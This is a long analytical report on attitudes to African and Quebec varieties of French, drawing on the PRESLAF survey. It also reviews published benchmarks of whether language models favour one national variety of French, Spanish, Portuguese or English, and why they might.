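The most ambitious recent study of speakers' views is PRESLAF, which the OIF commissioned to examine how people use and regard different kinds of French. It ran from 2019 to 2022. The OIF's latest report lists ten participating territories: Benin, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Lebanon, Madagascar, Morocco, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Chad, and Réunion and Mayotte taken together. An earlier analysis by the OIF's language observatory, in the same 2022 volume as the city portraits by Bougma and Marcoux, lists Algeria instead of Réunion and Mayotte but discards the Algerian answers because there were too few. Senegal did not take part.

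About sixty academics worked on the study under Comlan Fantognon of the University of Grenoble-Alpes. They reviewed 1,225 publications, held 425 interviews, analysed more than 4,135 questionnaires and observed 157 classes. They recruited respondents by quota and weighted the answers by age, sex, occupation, country and type of area. The pandemic disrupted the fieldwork, and many people answered online. The observatory treats the study as a pilot that shows general tendencies. That seems right, and small differences between countries deserve little weight.

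From this material the researchers identified 32 varieties of French. They called them "supposed" varieties because speakers and experts accept that they exist, and often have names for them, but hardly anyone has described them, codified them, prepared them for teaching or had such work scientifically validated. The boundaries are also unclear. People confuse a variety with a register such as slang, or with switching between languages in mid-sentence. Of the respondents who believed that their country had varieties of French, 80% described them first by register, for instance as "popular" or "street" French, before giving a name like Nouchi or a national label. The researchers wondered whether "style" might be a better word than "variety".

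The proportion who thought such varieties exist was 68% in Cameroon, 65% in Côte d'Ivoire and 56% in the Democratic Republic of Congo, but only 1% in Benin. The overall figure was 46% in the 2022 analysis, although the 2026 report gives it as more than half.

Of the respondents who knew French, 65% said they mainly spoke "standard" or "academic" French, and 21% said "popular". Ivorians chose "popular" most often, at 48%. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, 78% said they spoke standard or academic French, although a majority said that local varieties existed. In Morocco, 6% said they spoke a mixture of French and other languages, and almost nobody did elsewhere. The observatory concluded that people were reluctant to appear to lack a proper command of French.

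The researchers then asked those who believed the varieties existed whether schools could teach them. A small majority, 56%, said no, and the proportion was higher in the three countries where most people had said that varieties existed. The most common reason, which 86% of the sceptics gave, was that these kinds of French had no standard form or rules. Outright disapproval was less common, at 36%. The researchers asked whether teaching the varieties was possible, not whether it was desirable, so the answers don't amount to a rejection. They do show a circular problem, because schools can't teach a variety until someone codifies it, and there is little demand for that while schools don't teach it.

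Among people who worked in education, 43% thought that using different varieties in class helped pupils acquire French, but only 22% thought it improved the quality of learning in general, and 18% thought it helped pupils succeed at school. Teachers who allowed local forms often used them to point out how these forms departed from the norm.

What observers recorded in class differed from what teachers reported in the questionnaires. Only 1% of teachers said they mixed French with other languages, but observers recorded switching between languages in 49% of lessons. Some observers may have counted any use of an African language as switching, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The gap ran the other way for varieties of French, with 29% of teachers reporting that they used popular French or youth speech and observers noting popular or local forms in about 7% of classes. Côte d'Ivoire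 was an exception. Teachers there used local French in 47% of the observed classes, always alongside everyday standard French.

### Praise for varieties, and a limit to it

In its speeches and reports, the OIF celebrates the diversity of French. Humbert, a sociolinguist at the University of Fribourg, examined four editions of the OIF's report on French, from 2010 to 2022, and records of the seminars behind them, to see which of the experts' ideas the organisation had kept.

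His clearest example of a limit comes from the 2018 edition, which sorts varieties by origin. The report welcomes those that arise from a need to name local things or from contact between languages. But it warns that coded speech, which a group creates so that outsiders will not understand, carries "risks of fragmentation" for the French-speaking world, and the example it gives is Nouchi. In an interview that follows, the Ivorian linguist Jean-Martial Kouamé says that nobody should regard these varieties as a threat. Humbert points out that the reports express no comparable worry about children in France, Belgium, Quebec or Switzerland.

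He also shows what happened to PRESLAF, whose researchers had judged the OIF's education policies in Africa a partial failure and recommended rethinking teaching so that local varieties could help pupils learn. The observatory published the figures with its own interpretation and left out most of the recommendations. It wrote that speakers do not deny the varieties but do not seem to claim them either. Humbert concludes that the North continues to write the norm that people in the South have to master.

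The pattern he describes is real, but his evidence consists of documents, and the answers gave the observatory some reason for caution. People who say they speak standard French, and who doubt that schools could teach anything else, are not obviously asking for a new norm. The fear of fragmentation is harder to defend. Paris also has slang that outsiders cannot follow, and most Ivorians who speak Nouchi use another variety of French on other occasions.

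The OIF has also shifted since Humbert noticed its observatory avoiding the term "endogenous norms". In the OIF's 2026 report, Fantognon himself summarises PRESLAF and ties the standing of French as a language with several centres to the continued recognition of such norms. He adds that nobody should codify a local variety without involving its speakers, but the report does not commit any government to involving them.

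### What a model could aim for

Alignment is difficult here because three reasonable guides to "good French in Abidjan" conflict. Usage differs from that of France, sometimes in ways that educated Ivorians don't notice. Few reference works establish which differences are acceptable in formal writing. And many speakers, when asked, name the school norm as their own. Quebec's language office can supply an answer key, whatever its faults, for a test of Quebec French, but no Ivorian office could do the same for Ivorian French.

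Asking local raters would only partly help. If Ivorian raters were as keen to appear correct as the PRESLAF respondents, they might mark down forms they use every day, and preference tuning would then remove those forms from the model. A developer who relied on recordings of conversation instead could end up with a model that used informal spoken French in a letter to a bank. Whether speakers' attachment to the school norm makes it fair to hold them to it is a separate, ethical question.

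The word "standard" is also ambiguous, since the survey did not ask respondents whose standard they meant. A teacher in Abidjan who writes *chicotter* in a report may consider her French standard because the word is normal among the educated people she knows. Her answer would then count as support for the school norm, although a strict Parisian editor would query the word. Some of the 65% may be following a local norm without calling it one.

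A developer could apply the old test from the inventory by collecting Ivorian newspapers, court judgments, exam papers and official letters, and looking for local words and turns of phrase that recur across many writers and that editors leave alone. These would be better evidence of an Ivorian standard than song lyrics or a survey. The differences from metropolitan French might be modest, and might lie more in vocabulary and courtesy than in grammar. A model built on such texts would write the girl in Abidjan a formal letter to her teacher that looked local only in places. It would still need to understand her if she asked for the letter in Nouchi.

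## Do language models favour one country's variety?

Published tests show that language models favour one country's variety in French, Spanish and Portuguese, but not always that of the former colonial power. Models choose the right meaning for idioms from France more often than for idioms from Quebec. They recognise the vocabulary of Spain better than that of other Spanish-speaking countries. Most models write Brazilian Portuguese unless asked for another variety.

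The tests behind these results measure different abilities. Some measure understanding, such as whether a model can match a phrase to its meaning or transcribe a recording. Acceptability tests measure which sentences a model treats as correct. Others measure which variety a model writes by default, when the prompt doesn't suggest one. The French tests cover understanding and acceptability but not the default variety, which a user in Montreal or Abidjan would notice first.

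### Idioms from Quebec and France

The most direct comparison between two varieties of French is *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap*, by a group at Université Laval in Quebec City. The researchers collected 4,633 Quebec phrases, 171 Quebec words and 4,938 phrases from metropolitan French. A model had to pick the right definition of each from ten options, so guessing would succeed about 10% of the time. One of the Quebec phrases is *attache ta tuque avec de la broche*, literally "fasten your woolly hat with wire", which means "brace yourself". The metropolitan equivalent is *attache ta ceinture*, "fasten your seat belt".

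This is a test of understanding. The question included the phrase's origin, Quebec or France, so the results don't show how a model would interpret the phrase without that information.

The researchers tested 111 models and compared each model's score on the two sets of phrases. They counted a difference as significant only if chance would produce one that large less than one time in a thousand. By this test, 73 models (65.77%) did better on metropolitan phrases and 10 (9.01%) did better on Quebec phrases. The other 28 showed no significant difference.

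These percentages depend on which models the researchers chose, many of which were very small. Forty of the 111 did worse than random guessing on at least one of the Quebec sets. The paper argues that training on metropolitan French actively misleads models about Quebec idioms. But Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, got only 2% of the Quebec phrases right and 0.4% of the metropolitan ones. Scores so far below chance on both sets suggest that it failed to answer in the required form, a single number counted from zero. Nearly all of the ten models that favoured Quebec also scored below 20%, so their results are weak evidence of a real preference.

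Of the 27 models that scored above 80% on both Quebec sets, 25 still did significantly better on metropolitan phrases. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for a selection of models from the paper's full results.

| Model | Quebec words | Quebec phrases | Metropolitan phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.4 | 95.4 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5 | 90.7 | 98.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 95.9 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
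| Mistral Large | 90.6 | 84.0 | 96.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 85.4 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 74.9 | 53.9 | 81.5 |
| Chocolatine-2 14B | 12.3 | 11.3 | 72.1 |

For the best models, the gap is small in percentage points but large as a ratio of error rates. GPT-5.1 missed about 2% of the metropolitan phrases and 10% of the Quebec ones. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones in this table, and the gap may have narrowed.

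Fine-tuning for French did not help Chocolatine-2 with Quebec phrases, on which it did hardly better than guessing, though it did well on metropolitan ones. Its developer trained it on English texts that software had translated into metropolitan French. Older French models such as CamemBERT also learned from the French of France, according to *Low-Resource Dialect Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on retraining small models on Quebec text.

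Kimi K2, a Chinese model, scored the same on Quebec and metropolitan idioms. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than Kimi K2 on the Quebec idioms, at 84%, and far higher on the metropolitan ones, at 96%. A developer who looked only at the gap between the two scores would therefore prefer Kimi K2, even though it did worse on both sets.

The researchers argue that Quebecers who want a model to understand them must pay for a proprietary one and hand over their data, and they call this "a form of AI colonization". Their results weaken this claim, because two open models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, both scored about 83% on Quebec phrases. However, few people could run models that large on their own computers, and the researchers could run only models of up to about 32 billion parameters.

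### Are the two sets equally hard?

Nobody has shown that the metropolitan and Quebec phrases are equally familiar to their own speakers. Most of the metropolitan phrases came from *Les 1001 expressions préférées des Français*, a book of French people's favourite expressions. The Quebec phrases came mainly from dictionaries of expressions and proverbs, which tend to include rare and old-fashioned sayings as well as common ones, so a Quebecer might not know all of them. The researchers had no human scores for either set but say they want to collect some.

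Part of the gap for the best models probably comes from the obscurity of some phrases and not from Quebec French as such. The 171 Quebec words are probably common, because they came from websites for tourists, students and newcomers. Claude Opus 4.1 got all but one of them right, slightly better than its score on metropolitan phrases, and GPT-5.1 came within three points of its metropolitan score. This evidence is not conclusive, since single words differ from phrases and models may have memorised popular web pages. Weaker models such as Aya Expanse showed a gap even on the words.

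A proper test would give both sets of phrases to people in Quebec and in France. If Quebecers knew their phrases as well as people in France knew theirs, the remaining gap would be a fault in the models. If Quebecers also had trouble with the Quebec phrases, that would mean the metropolitan set is easier.

Even a perfect score would not show that a model could use the idioms well, because it could choose the right definition and still use the phrase in the wrong setting. The researchers give the example of *lâcher son fou*, to let loose and have fun, which suits a Friday night among friends but not a business meeting.

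### Grammar tests with official answers

The same group built two acceptability tests from the online usage guide of Quebec's language office, the OQLF, so the correct answers follow the office's norm.

For the first of these, Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues (2025), in *QFrBLiMP*, assembled 1,761 minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one small element, with one correct and one incorrect. They did not ask the models any questions. Instead, they calculated how strongly each of 77 open models expected each sentence, using a measure called perplexity:

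PPL(s) = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

Here n is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the sentence, and P is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. A lower perplexity means that the model assigns higher probabilities to the sentence's tokens on average. The model passes an item if the correct sentence has the lower perplexity.

Larger models got about 85–90% of the pairs right, just below the score of twelve Quebec students. Nearly all the models also did better on these pairs than on 255 pairs of general French from another benchmark, so this test shows no preference for the French of France.

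The test doesn't show a tilt towards Quebec either. Many of the pairs concern rules that Quebec and France share, such as adjective agreement, negation and the choice between the verb endings *-é* and *-er*, so a model trained only on Parisian newspapers could do well on them. The test is therefore better evidence that models have learned French grammar than that they have learned Quebec's norm. The general French set is also much smaller and was generated automatically, whereas people edited the Quebec pairs by hand.

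Using official advice as an answer key would also penalise a model for sharing the students' intuitions where these differ from the advice. The majority of students chose the official answer on only 80% of the pairs about which complement a verb takes and 81% of the pairs about word meaning.

In the second test, *QFrCoLA* (Beauchemin and Khoury, 2025) had models classify 25,153 separate sentences from the usage guide as acceptable or not. It also included 2,675 sentences from the Académie française's advice column, *Dire, ne pas dire*. The open models tested without further training had about seven billion parameters, and all are now out of date. None did better on the Quebec sentences than a rule that calls every sentence acceptable, which is right about 69% of the time. They failed on the Académie's sentences too, so the results show no preference between the two authorities.

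Lucie, a French model of about this size, scored above 80% in 17 of the 20 minimal-pair categories, but as a classifier it did worse than the simple rule. It had evidently learned much of the grammar but could not apply it when asked directly for a judgement. A bad result on a direct question is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't learned a variety.

The test may also misjudge models on anglicisms, which are words or constructions borrowed from English. The OQLF rejects *rencontrer les besoins*, modelled on "meet the needs", in favour of *répondre aux besoins*. Beauchemin and Khoury observe that borrowings from English are common on the web and appear even in official teaching materials. A model could accept the rejected phrase because it had learned from Quebecers, and the test would count this as an error in its Quebec French.

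### Speech from Quebec

Speech recognition is the most practical of the Quebec tests, since a voice assistant can't help someone whose words it gets wrong. *Benchmarking Large Pretrained Multilingual Models on Québec French Speech Recognition* (Serrand, Boulianne and Morsli, 2025) used 27 hours of recordings from two public inquiries in Quebec to measure the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

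The best publicly available model, a version of OpenAI's Whisper, had an error rate of 8.2%, and typical models had a rate of about 14%. Published error rates for French on standard benchmarks are much lower. But those benchmarks use recordings of people reading aloud in good conditions, while the inquiry witnesses spoke spontaneously in an echoing room and sometimes over one another. Serrand and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of the accent from these other causes. A fair comparison would need recordings of a similar inquiry in France.

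Two results suggest that a "French" or "Canadian French" label is a poor guide to performance. Versions of Whisper that developers had fine-tuned for French made more errors than the original multilingual model. The cloud services that Serrand and colleagues ran with a Canadian French setting had error rates of 10–15%, worse than Whisper without one. A tiny model that they trained only on 782 hours of Quebec recordings matched the best Whisper version, but it had an advantage because its training data came from the same inquiries as the test data.

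### How little is known about African French

No published test appears to measure whether chat models favour metropolitan French over the standard French of Dakar, Abidjan or Kinshasa, even though most French speakers live in Africa. *CARTE* notes a lack of benchmarks for regional and cultural knowledge across the French-speaking world, but covers only the 13 regions of European France.

The nearest thing is a very small pilot study, *CamSpokenNLI*, for which Ebika (2026) wrote and recorded 114 items in Camfranglais, the mixed speech of Cameroonian towns. Each item pairs a statement with a second one that follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. For example, *la light est off à Molyko depuis deux jours* ("the electricity in Molyko has been off for two days") implies *Molyko n'a pas la light* ("Molyko has no electricity").

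Ebika trained XLM-RoBERTa, an older and fairly small language model, to sort the written pairs. It was right 46.2% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. But it did just as well, at 47.1%, when it saw only the second statement of each pair. The result is therefore not good evidence that the model understood Camfranglais, because it may have relied on cues in the wording instead of working out how the two statements were related. One such cue was negation, which never occurred in the second statement when the two were unrelated.

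The result was clearer for the recordings. Whisper's largest model got 45.5% of the words wrong when Ebika set it to French, and 64.9% when it had to identify the language itself, labelling 24 of the 114 recordings as Haitian Creole. Its error rate on the Quebec inquiries was only 8.4%, even though Ebika recorded in a quiet room. Camfranglais has no standard spelling, so a correctly heard word can count as an error, which inflates the figure, but spelling is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

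Ebika describes most of the study's limits. One person wrote, recorded and labelled everything. He comes from Buea, in the English-speaking part of Cameroon, and his Camfranglais may differ from that of Douala or Yaoundé. He didn't test any chat model. He also had no matching items in standard French, so the study can't show that a model favours one variety over another. Camfranglais is informal mixed speech, so a model's difficulties with it are weak evidence of how it would handle a Cameroonian newspaper or court judgment.

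The dialect categories available in speech research are coarse. *Voxlect* (2025), a benchmark for identifying dialects from recordings, sorts French speakers into four groups: France, its European neighbours, Canada and Africa. All of Africa is one category, while the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia has its own because many recordings come from there. A system built on these categories would not distinguish a Dakar accent from a Kinshasa one.

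English in Africa has received more attention. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) reports results by country and accent. Some systems got only 12–18% of words wrong for Kenyan and Ugandan speakers, but many got more than 25% wrong for West and North African speakers. A single average for the continent would hide these differences, and could hide similar ones in French.

### Spanish: Spain first, but not simply because of text

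Research on Spanish compares many more countries. *Digital Linguistic Bias in Spanish* (Kawasaki, 2026) tested three OpenAI models, all since superseded, on everyday vocabulary from 21 countries. The correct answers came from VARILEX, a database covering 934 concepts, in which local linguists marked the words that predominate in each country. For "car", it lists only *coche* for Spain but *automóvil* and *carro* for Venezuela.

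Kawasaki used two kinds of question. In the first, the model had to say whether a person from a given country would use a given word, but the scores depended heavily on how many words the database marked as correct for that country. In the second, which was more reliable, the model was given all the words for a concept and had to select those that a person from the country would use. Like the Quebec idiom test, both formats measure knowledge of a named variety rather than what a model writes unprompted.

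For the second format, Kawasaki compared the set of correct words, A, with the set that the model chose, B. The Jaccard coefficient is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A model can get some words right by luck, so Kawasaki subtracted the value that random choices would be expected to produce, E[J], and rescaled the result so that a perfect answer still scores 1:

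J_adj = (J − E[J]) / (1 − E[J])

Suppose a model picks *coche* and *carro* for Spain from a list of six words. Only *coche* is correct, so J is 0.5. Picking two words at random would give about 0.125, so the adjusted score is about 0.43.

GPT-5.1 did best overall, with an average of 0.34. It scored 0.51 for Spain, 0.45 for Argentina, 0.41 for Equatorial Guinea and 0.38 for Mexico. Its scores for most other countries were between 0.28 and 0.37, but it scored only 0.14 for Chile. Even for Spain, the model's choices matched the database only moderately well.

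The obvious explanation is that models know best the countries that produce the most text, and an earlier study, *Es igual pero no es lo mismo* (Mayor-Rocher, Pozo and colleagues, 2025), supported it. The study gave nine models, most of them small, 30 multiple-choice questions on grammar and vocabulary, and asked them to answer as a native speaker of each of seven varieties of Spanish. All nine did best as speakers from Spain. GPT-4o, the strongest, got 29 answers right for Spain but only 21 for Mexico and Central America, although Mexico has more Spanish speakers than any other country. The average scores for the seven varieties correlated strongly (0.94) with the amount of web text from each area.

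Kawasaki used the same collection of web text and found no significant correlation, either across the 21 countries or across larger areas. The two results can be reconciled. Spain has far more text than any other country and also the best scores, so with only seven data points it could produce a high correlation almost by itself. The amount of text may explain why Spain comes first, but not the order of the other countries.

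Equatorial Guinea has the least text of the 21 countries but came third, probably because its vocabulary is close to Spain's, so a model that has learned the words used in Spain gets many of the Equatorial Guinean answers right.

Chile is the opposite case, with a lot of text and the worst score, but the answer key may be wrong. For "car", VARILEX marks *carro* and *coche* as the Chilean words, and the model lost marks for choosing *auto*, *automóvil* and *máquina*. Yet *auto* is the everyday word in Chile. GPT-4o also did fairly well on Chilean Spanish in the earlier study, with 24 correct answers out of 30, its third-best result. Kawasaki acknowledges a mismatch between the traditional descriptions and the web, and calls for further study. Correcting Chile's score is unlikely to create a strong link between text and scores across the other twenty countries, but its last place should not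 be treated as evidence about models until someone has checked the key.

### Portuguese: what models write without being told

Unlike the French and Spanish studies, *P3B3* (Ferreira, Vieira and colleagues, 2026) measured which variety a model produces by default. Two language experts wrote 74 conversations, with 203 user messages, in Portuguese that could come from either Portugal or Brazil. The topics call for words that differ between the two countries. In one, the user's car is at the garage and they ask what transport they could take instead. A model that recommends the bus has to write either *autocarro*, as in Portugal, or *ônibus*, as in Brazil.

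Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the answers from 0 (fully Brazilian) to 100 (fully European). Ferreira and colleagues compared its grades with those of two linguists on 200 answers. Gemini's grades agreed with the linguists' grades at least as closely as the linguists' grades agreed with each other.

The study tested each of 20 models with no instruction about variety, with an instruction to write Brazilian Portuguese, and with an instruction to write European Portuguese. The results with instructions show the model's controllability, which is how well a user can steer it away from its default.

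| Model | No instruction | Told to write Brazilian | Told to write European |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabiá-4 | 8.1 | 4.6 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.3 | 6.7 | 67.8 |
| Apertus 70B | 16.1 | 8.6 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.5 | 11.9 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49.2 | 7.3 | 98.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.7 | 4.1 | 99.8 |
| AMALIA 9B | 91.2 | 34.8 | 95.9 |

Without instructions, 16 of the 20 models clearly favoured Brazilian Portuguese, scoring about 35 or lower. Only AMALIA, a model trained specifically on European Portuguese, strongly favoured that variety. Some larger and more recent models scored close to the middle, and Gemini 3 Flash leaned slightly towards European Portuguese. It was grading its own answers, but a separate classifier gave it almost the same score. Models therefore do not inevitably favour Brazilian Portuguese, and results from older or smaller ones may exaggerate the tendency.

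However, a model could score near 50 by writing some answers in each variety or by mixing the two within an answer. Neither would suit a reader in Lisbon or São Paulo, who would normally expect one consistent standard. The linguists found mixed answers from weaker models instructed to write European Portuguese, including some with Brazilian grammar and a few words from Portugal.

Most models could write Brazilian Portuguese on request, but their ability to write European Portuguese varied much more. When told to write European Portuguese, Qwen3 8B, an older small model, scored only 32.7, while its successor, Qwen3.5 9B, scored 86.1. Models that followed the instruction weakly at first also tended to drift back towards Brazilian Portuguese as the conversation went on, so one request at the start is not enough for them.

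AMALIA had the reverse problem. It still scored 34.8 when told to write Brazilian Portuguese, much higher than most other models. Sabiá-4, a Brazilian model, switched to European Portuguese far more successfully than AMALIA switched to Brazilian. A model built for one country can therefore switch to another country's standard, but not every such model does so reliably.

Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark leaves out Angola, Mozambique and Cape Verde. A scale with Brazil at one end and Portugal at the other cannot represent an Angolan answer that matches neither.

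### Prestige, population and text

A variety can dominate a shared language because people regard it as the best, or because it has the most speakers or the most text. These three often go together, but only partly in Portuguese and Spanish.

Most models default to the Portuguese of Brazil, which has far more people and text than Portugal, even though Portugal is the former colonial power and has a long-established standard. Being the former colonial power is therefore not enough to make a country's variety the default. In Spanish, models recognise the vocabulary of Spain better than that of Mexico, which has the largest population, so population alone doesn't determine which variety they recognise best. Spain has both prestige and the most web text, so the Spanish results can't show which of the two matters more. They also measure recognition rather than writing, and a model that recognises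 Spain's vocabulary best might still write a more Latin American Spanish when nobody specifies a country.

The amount of text available is the factor most consistent with the top of both rankings, but Equatorial Guinea shows that a variety can also benefit from resembling a well-documented one. According to *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap*, Kantharuban and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in dialects of 13 languages. Models generally did better on dialects with more training data, vocabulary closer to the prestige dialect, and richer speakers. Kawasaki found that richer Spanish-speaking countries also tend to have more text online, so the effects of wealth and text are hard to separate.

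French is a poor case for telling these causes apart, because France has the prestige, the largest group of native speakers and most of the text in the collections that developers have described. If models favour metropolitan French, any of these advantages could explain it. Most French speakers now live outside France, but many Africans who use French every day may write little of it online.

The Spanish results suggest what to expect for French in Africa. Formal writing from Dakar or Abidjan is often close to the metropolitan standard, so models may handle it well even if they have seen little of it, as they do with Spanish from Equatorial Guinea. They would be more likely to fail on words such as *essencerie*, or on local ways of paying a compliment. A model could therefore get a high average score on African newspapers and still handle poorly the features that make the French local.

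A French version of the Portuguese test would be fairly easy to build. Researchers could write neutral messages about filling up a car, inviting a colleague to lunch or sending an email, and record which words the model used. They could then repeat the conversations with an instruction to write for Montreal, Geneva or Abidjan. Grading would be harder than in Portuguese, since a single scale can't represent more than two centres and many words belong to several countries. For Abidjan, they would also first have to decide which local words count as standard.

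## How does one country's norm come to dominate a model?

A model's preference for the French of France or the English of the United States usually builds up from choices that developers make for other reasons, such as which websites to copy, which pages to discard, whom to hire as raters and what to test. Researchers have measured the effects of some of these choices well, at least in English, but for others, such as quality filters, there is little more than a plausible argument.

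### American English in the training text

The most complete study of how one country's norm comes to dominate a model compares American and British English. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Which English Do LLMs Prefer?*, looked for a preference for one or the other in the training text, in the tokenizers that split it into pieces, and in the models' answers. They compiled 1,813 word pairs. About a fifth are different words for the same thing, such as *elevator* and *lift*, and the rest differ only in spelling, such as *color* and *colour*.

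They counted these words in six large collections of training text and calculated the American share of each pair. For spelling, the American share averaged 73% in Wikipedia, 87% in BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels, and 75–77% in the other four collections, which consist wholly or partly of web pages. For vocabulary, the American share was lower, at 61–75%.

A word list misses differences of grammar and phrasing, such as *at the weekend* and *on the weekend*. Nayeem and Rafiei therefore devised a score called DiAlign. It takes every sequence of two to five words in a text, drops those that contain a name or consist only of very common words like "in the", and looks up how often each remaining sequence appears in American and British books from 1950 to 2022. If these frequencies are f_A and f_B, a sequence g has a direction and a weight:

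LR(g) = log₂( f_A / f_B )

w(g) = |f_A − f_B| / (f_A + f_B)

A positive LR indicates American English and a negative one British English. The weight w is small when the two frequencies are close, and DiAlign multiplies it by 1.5 if the sequence contains a word from the list. DiAlign then adds up LR × w separately for the American-leaning and British-leaning sequences, ignoring the minus signs, and labels the text with the variety that has the larger total.

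Suppose a text has one phrase that is three times as common in American books as in British ones, and another that is twice as common in British books as in American ones. Neither phrase contains a listed word. The first adds 1.58 × 0.5 = 0.79 to the American total, and the second adds 1 × 0.33 = 0.33 to the British total. The American share is about 70%, so DiAlign labels the text American.

The label matched the outlet's country for 93% of 1,500 short news texts, half from the BBC and half from the American site HuffPost. Some of this accuracy may come from differences in journalistic style, as Nayeem and Rafiei acknowledge. The score also has no neutral category, so a text with hardly any regional features usually still gets a label. Nayeem and Rafiei applied the score to 10,000 documents from each collection, and it labelled 72–80% of them American.

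### Quality filters

Before training a model, developers run programs that remove duplicates, spam and seemingly badly written pages from their web data, and others that check which language each page is in. A quality filter trained on Parisian newspapers as examples of good French might discard an Ivorian forum, and a language checker might reject a page in Camfranglais because it fails to identify the page as French.

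Both effects are plausible, but the English study can't confirm them. Two of its six collections, C4 and RefinedWeb, are filtered versions of the same web archive, and their American shares are almost identical. Nayeem and Rafiei did not examine the pages the filters removed, so their figures don't show whether filtering changed the balance. A developer could find out with little effort by counting the same word pairs before and after each filter.

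### Tokenisers and answers

A tokeniser splits text into the tokens that a model reads and writes. It usually keeps common words whole and breaks rare ones into several pieces. Nayeem and Rafiei found that GPT-4o's tokeniser used an average of 2.65 tokens per word for American spellings and 2.77 for British ones, a gap of 4.5%. Where the two varieties use different words, the gap was 16%. Since many services charge by the token, British usage can cost slightly more. Part of the spelling gap may reflect length, because British forms like *colour*, *travelling* and *programme* have more letters.

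The researchers then asked ten models 600 questions, half from Google searches and half from the discussion site Reddit. None contained a word from the list. The models had to answer in about 50 words, first in "English" and then in "British English". The table shows results for seven models on the search questions, next to the gaps in their tokenisers.

| Model | Extra tokens, British spellings | Extra tokens, British vocabulary | American answers, told "English" | American answers, told "British English" |
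|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.5% | 16.3% | 79% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.4% | 16.3% | 69% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3% | 12.7% | 75% | 42% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.9% | 13.9% | 74% | 48% |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 4.8% | 16.3% | 74% | 70% |
| Velvet 2B | −0.7% | 13.3% | 73% | 69% |
| Falcon3 7B | 4.9% | 18.7% | 74% | 66% |

Nayeem and Rafiei attribute the American default to both training text and tokenisers. The case for the text is good, since DiAlign labelled 66–79% of the default answers American across both sets of questions, close to its figure for the training documents. The models may be reproducing the mixture they learned from, and there is no sign in these figures that later training greatly increased the American share.

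The evidence that tokenisers cause one country's norm to dominate is weak. Gemma's tokeniser has the largest spelling gap in the table, yet Gemma gave the fewest American answers. Velvet's tokeniser has no significant spelling gap, but Velvet's answers were American about as often as the other models'. An uneven tokeniser is probably more a result of uneven text than a separate cause of what the model writes.

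A model's country of origin also made little difference. StableLM comes from a British company, but its default was as American as the other models'. Its token counts are identical to GPT-4's, probably because the company reused that tokeniser. The three models that changed least when told to write British English were also the three smallest, so they may have been poor at following instructions. The larger models still gave American answers to 42–51% of the search questions under that instruction. Some of those may be labelling errors, because a 50-word answer contains few regional features.

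The study compares stages without intervening in any of them. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models on different proportions of British text and compare their answers.

### Whose French is in the text?

No comparable count by country appears to exist for French. Information is available only for a few models whose developers described their data. According to *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap*, Lucie's developers collected its training text in France. CroissantLLM was trained on a multinational collection that includes documents from Quebec but heavily favours France.

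Large American models have often been trained on little French of any kind. French made up 0.16% of the training text of Llama 2, a 2023 Meta model, according to *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the French government's model-comparison site. If 1% of that French had come from Senegal, a figure invented for illustration, Senegalese French would have made up 16 parts per million of the training text.

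The linguist R. Raus proposed in 2024 that large pretraining collections might favour an "international" variety of each big pluricentric language, which for French would differ from the French of France. Regional variation would be under-represented, and the grammar would be more uniform, with patterns strongly influenced by English. A model trained on such text would avoid *septante* and *essencerie*, but also much that is distinctive in Parisian usage. The exploratory test of this hypothesis was brief and used only two corpora, which is too little to establish what happens across a whole pretraining collection.

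The idiom results in the last section count against the strongest form of this hypothesis. If models had learned a French that belongs to no particular country, they should do about as well on idioms from France as on idioms from Quebec, and most don't. But those results concern understanding, while Raus's hypothesis also covers how models construct sentences. Both accounts could be partly right, with words and idioms coming mainly from France and some sentence patterns from English.

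Mair (2024), in *More uniformity and more diversity at the same time*, describes something similar in English. He argues that models entrench North American standards worldwide, although the norms they follow don't fully match traditional ideas of educated usage. He also finds that they accommodate some nonstandard speech that appears in global entertainment, such as Jamaican Creole. He conjectures that other pluricentric languages are very likely affected too. If this holds for French, a model might handle Nouchi from rap lyrics more confidently than the formal French of an Ivorian ministry.

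Raus and Tonti (2025), in *L'intelligence artificielle pour préserver le français et l'italien*, argue that later supervised learning, in which people prepare examples for the model, can preserve regional variation and solve some problems caused by pretraining on undifferentiated French. They describe a tool called Inclusively, which rewrites administrative texts in inclusive language. Administrative writing is a favourable case because its conventions are fairly fixed and specialists can prepare good examples.

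### Translated examples

Developers who lack French examples for instruction tuning often translate English ones. French-Alpaca and Chocolatine both used examples translated by software that produced prestige French. A translation program generally uses the same French word for "lunch" or "seventy" each time. The model is then trained on thousands of good answers containing that word, with no label to show where the word comes from.

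None of the eight French models in the idiom test ranked among the best on Quebec French, which *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* attributes to their training data. Most of the models were small, however, so size could explain much of the result. The clearest case for the training-data explanation is Chocolatine, which had a very large gap between its scores on Quebec and metropolitan French idioms. But the test did not compare it with an otherwise identical model trained on original French texts, and its weakness may have begun in pretraining.

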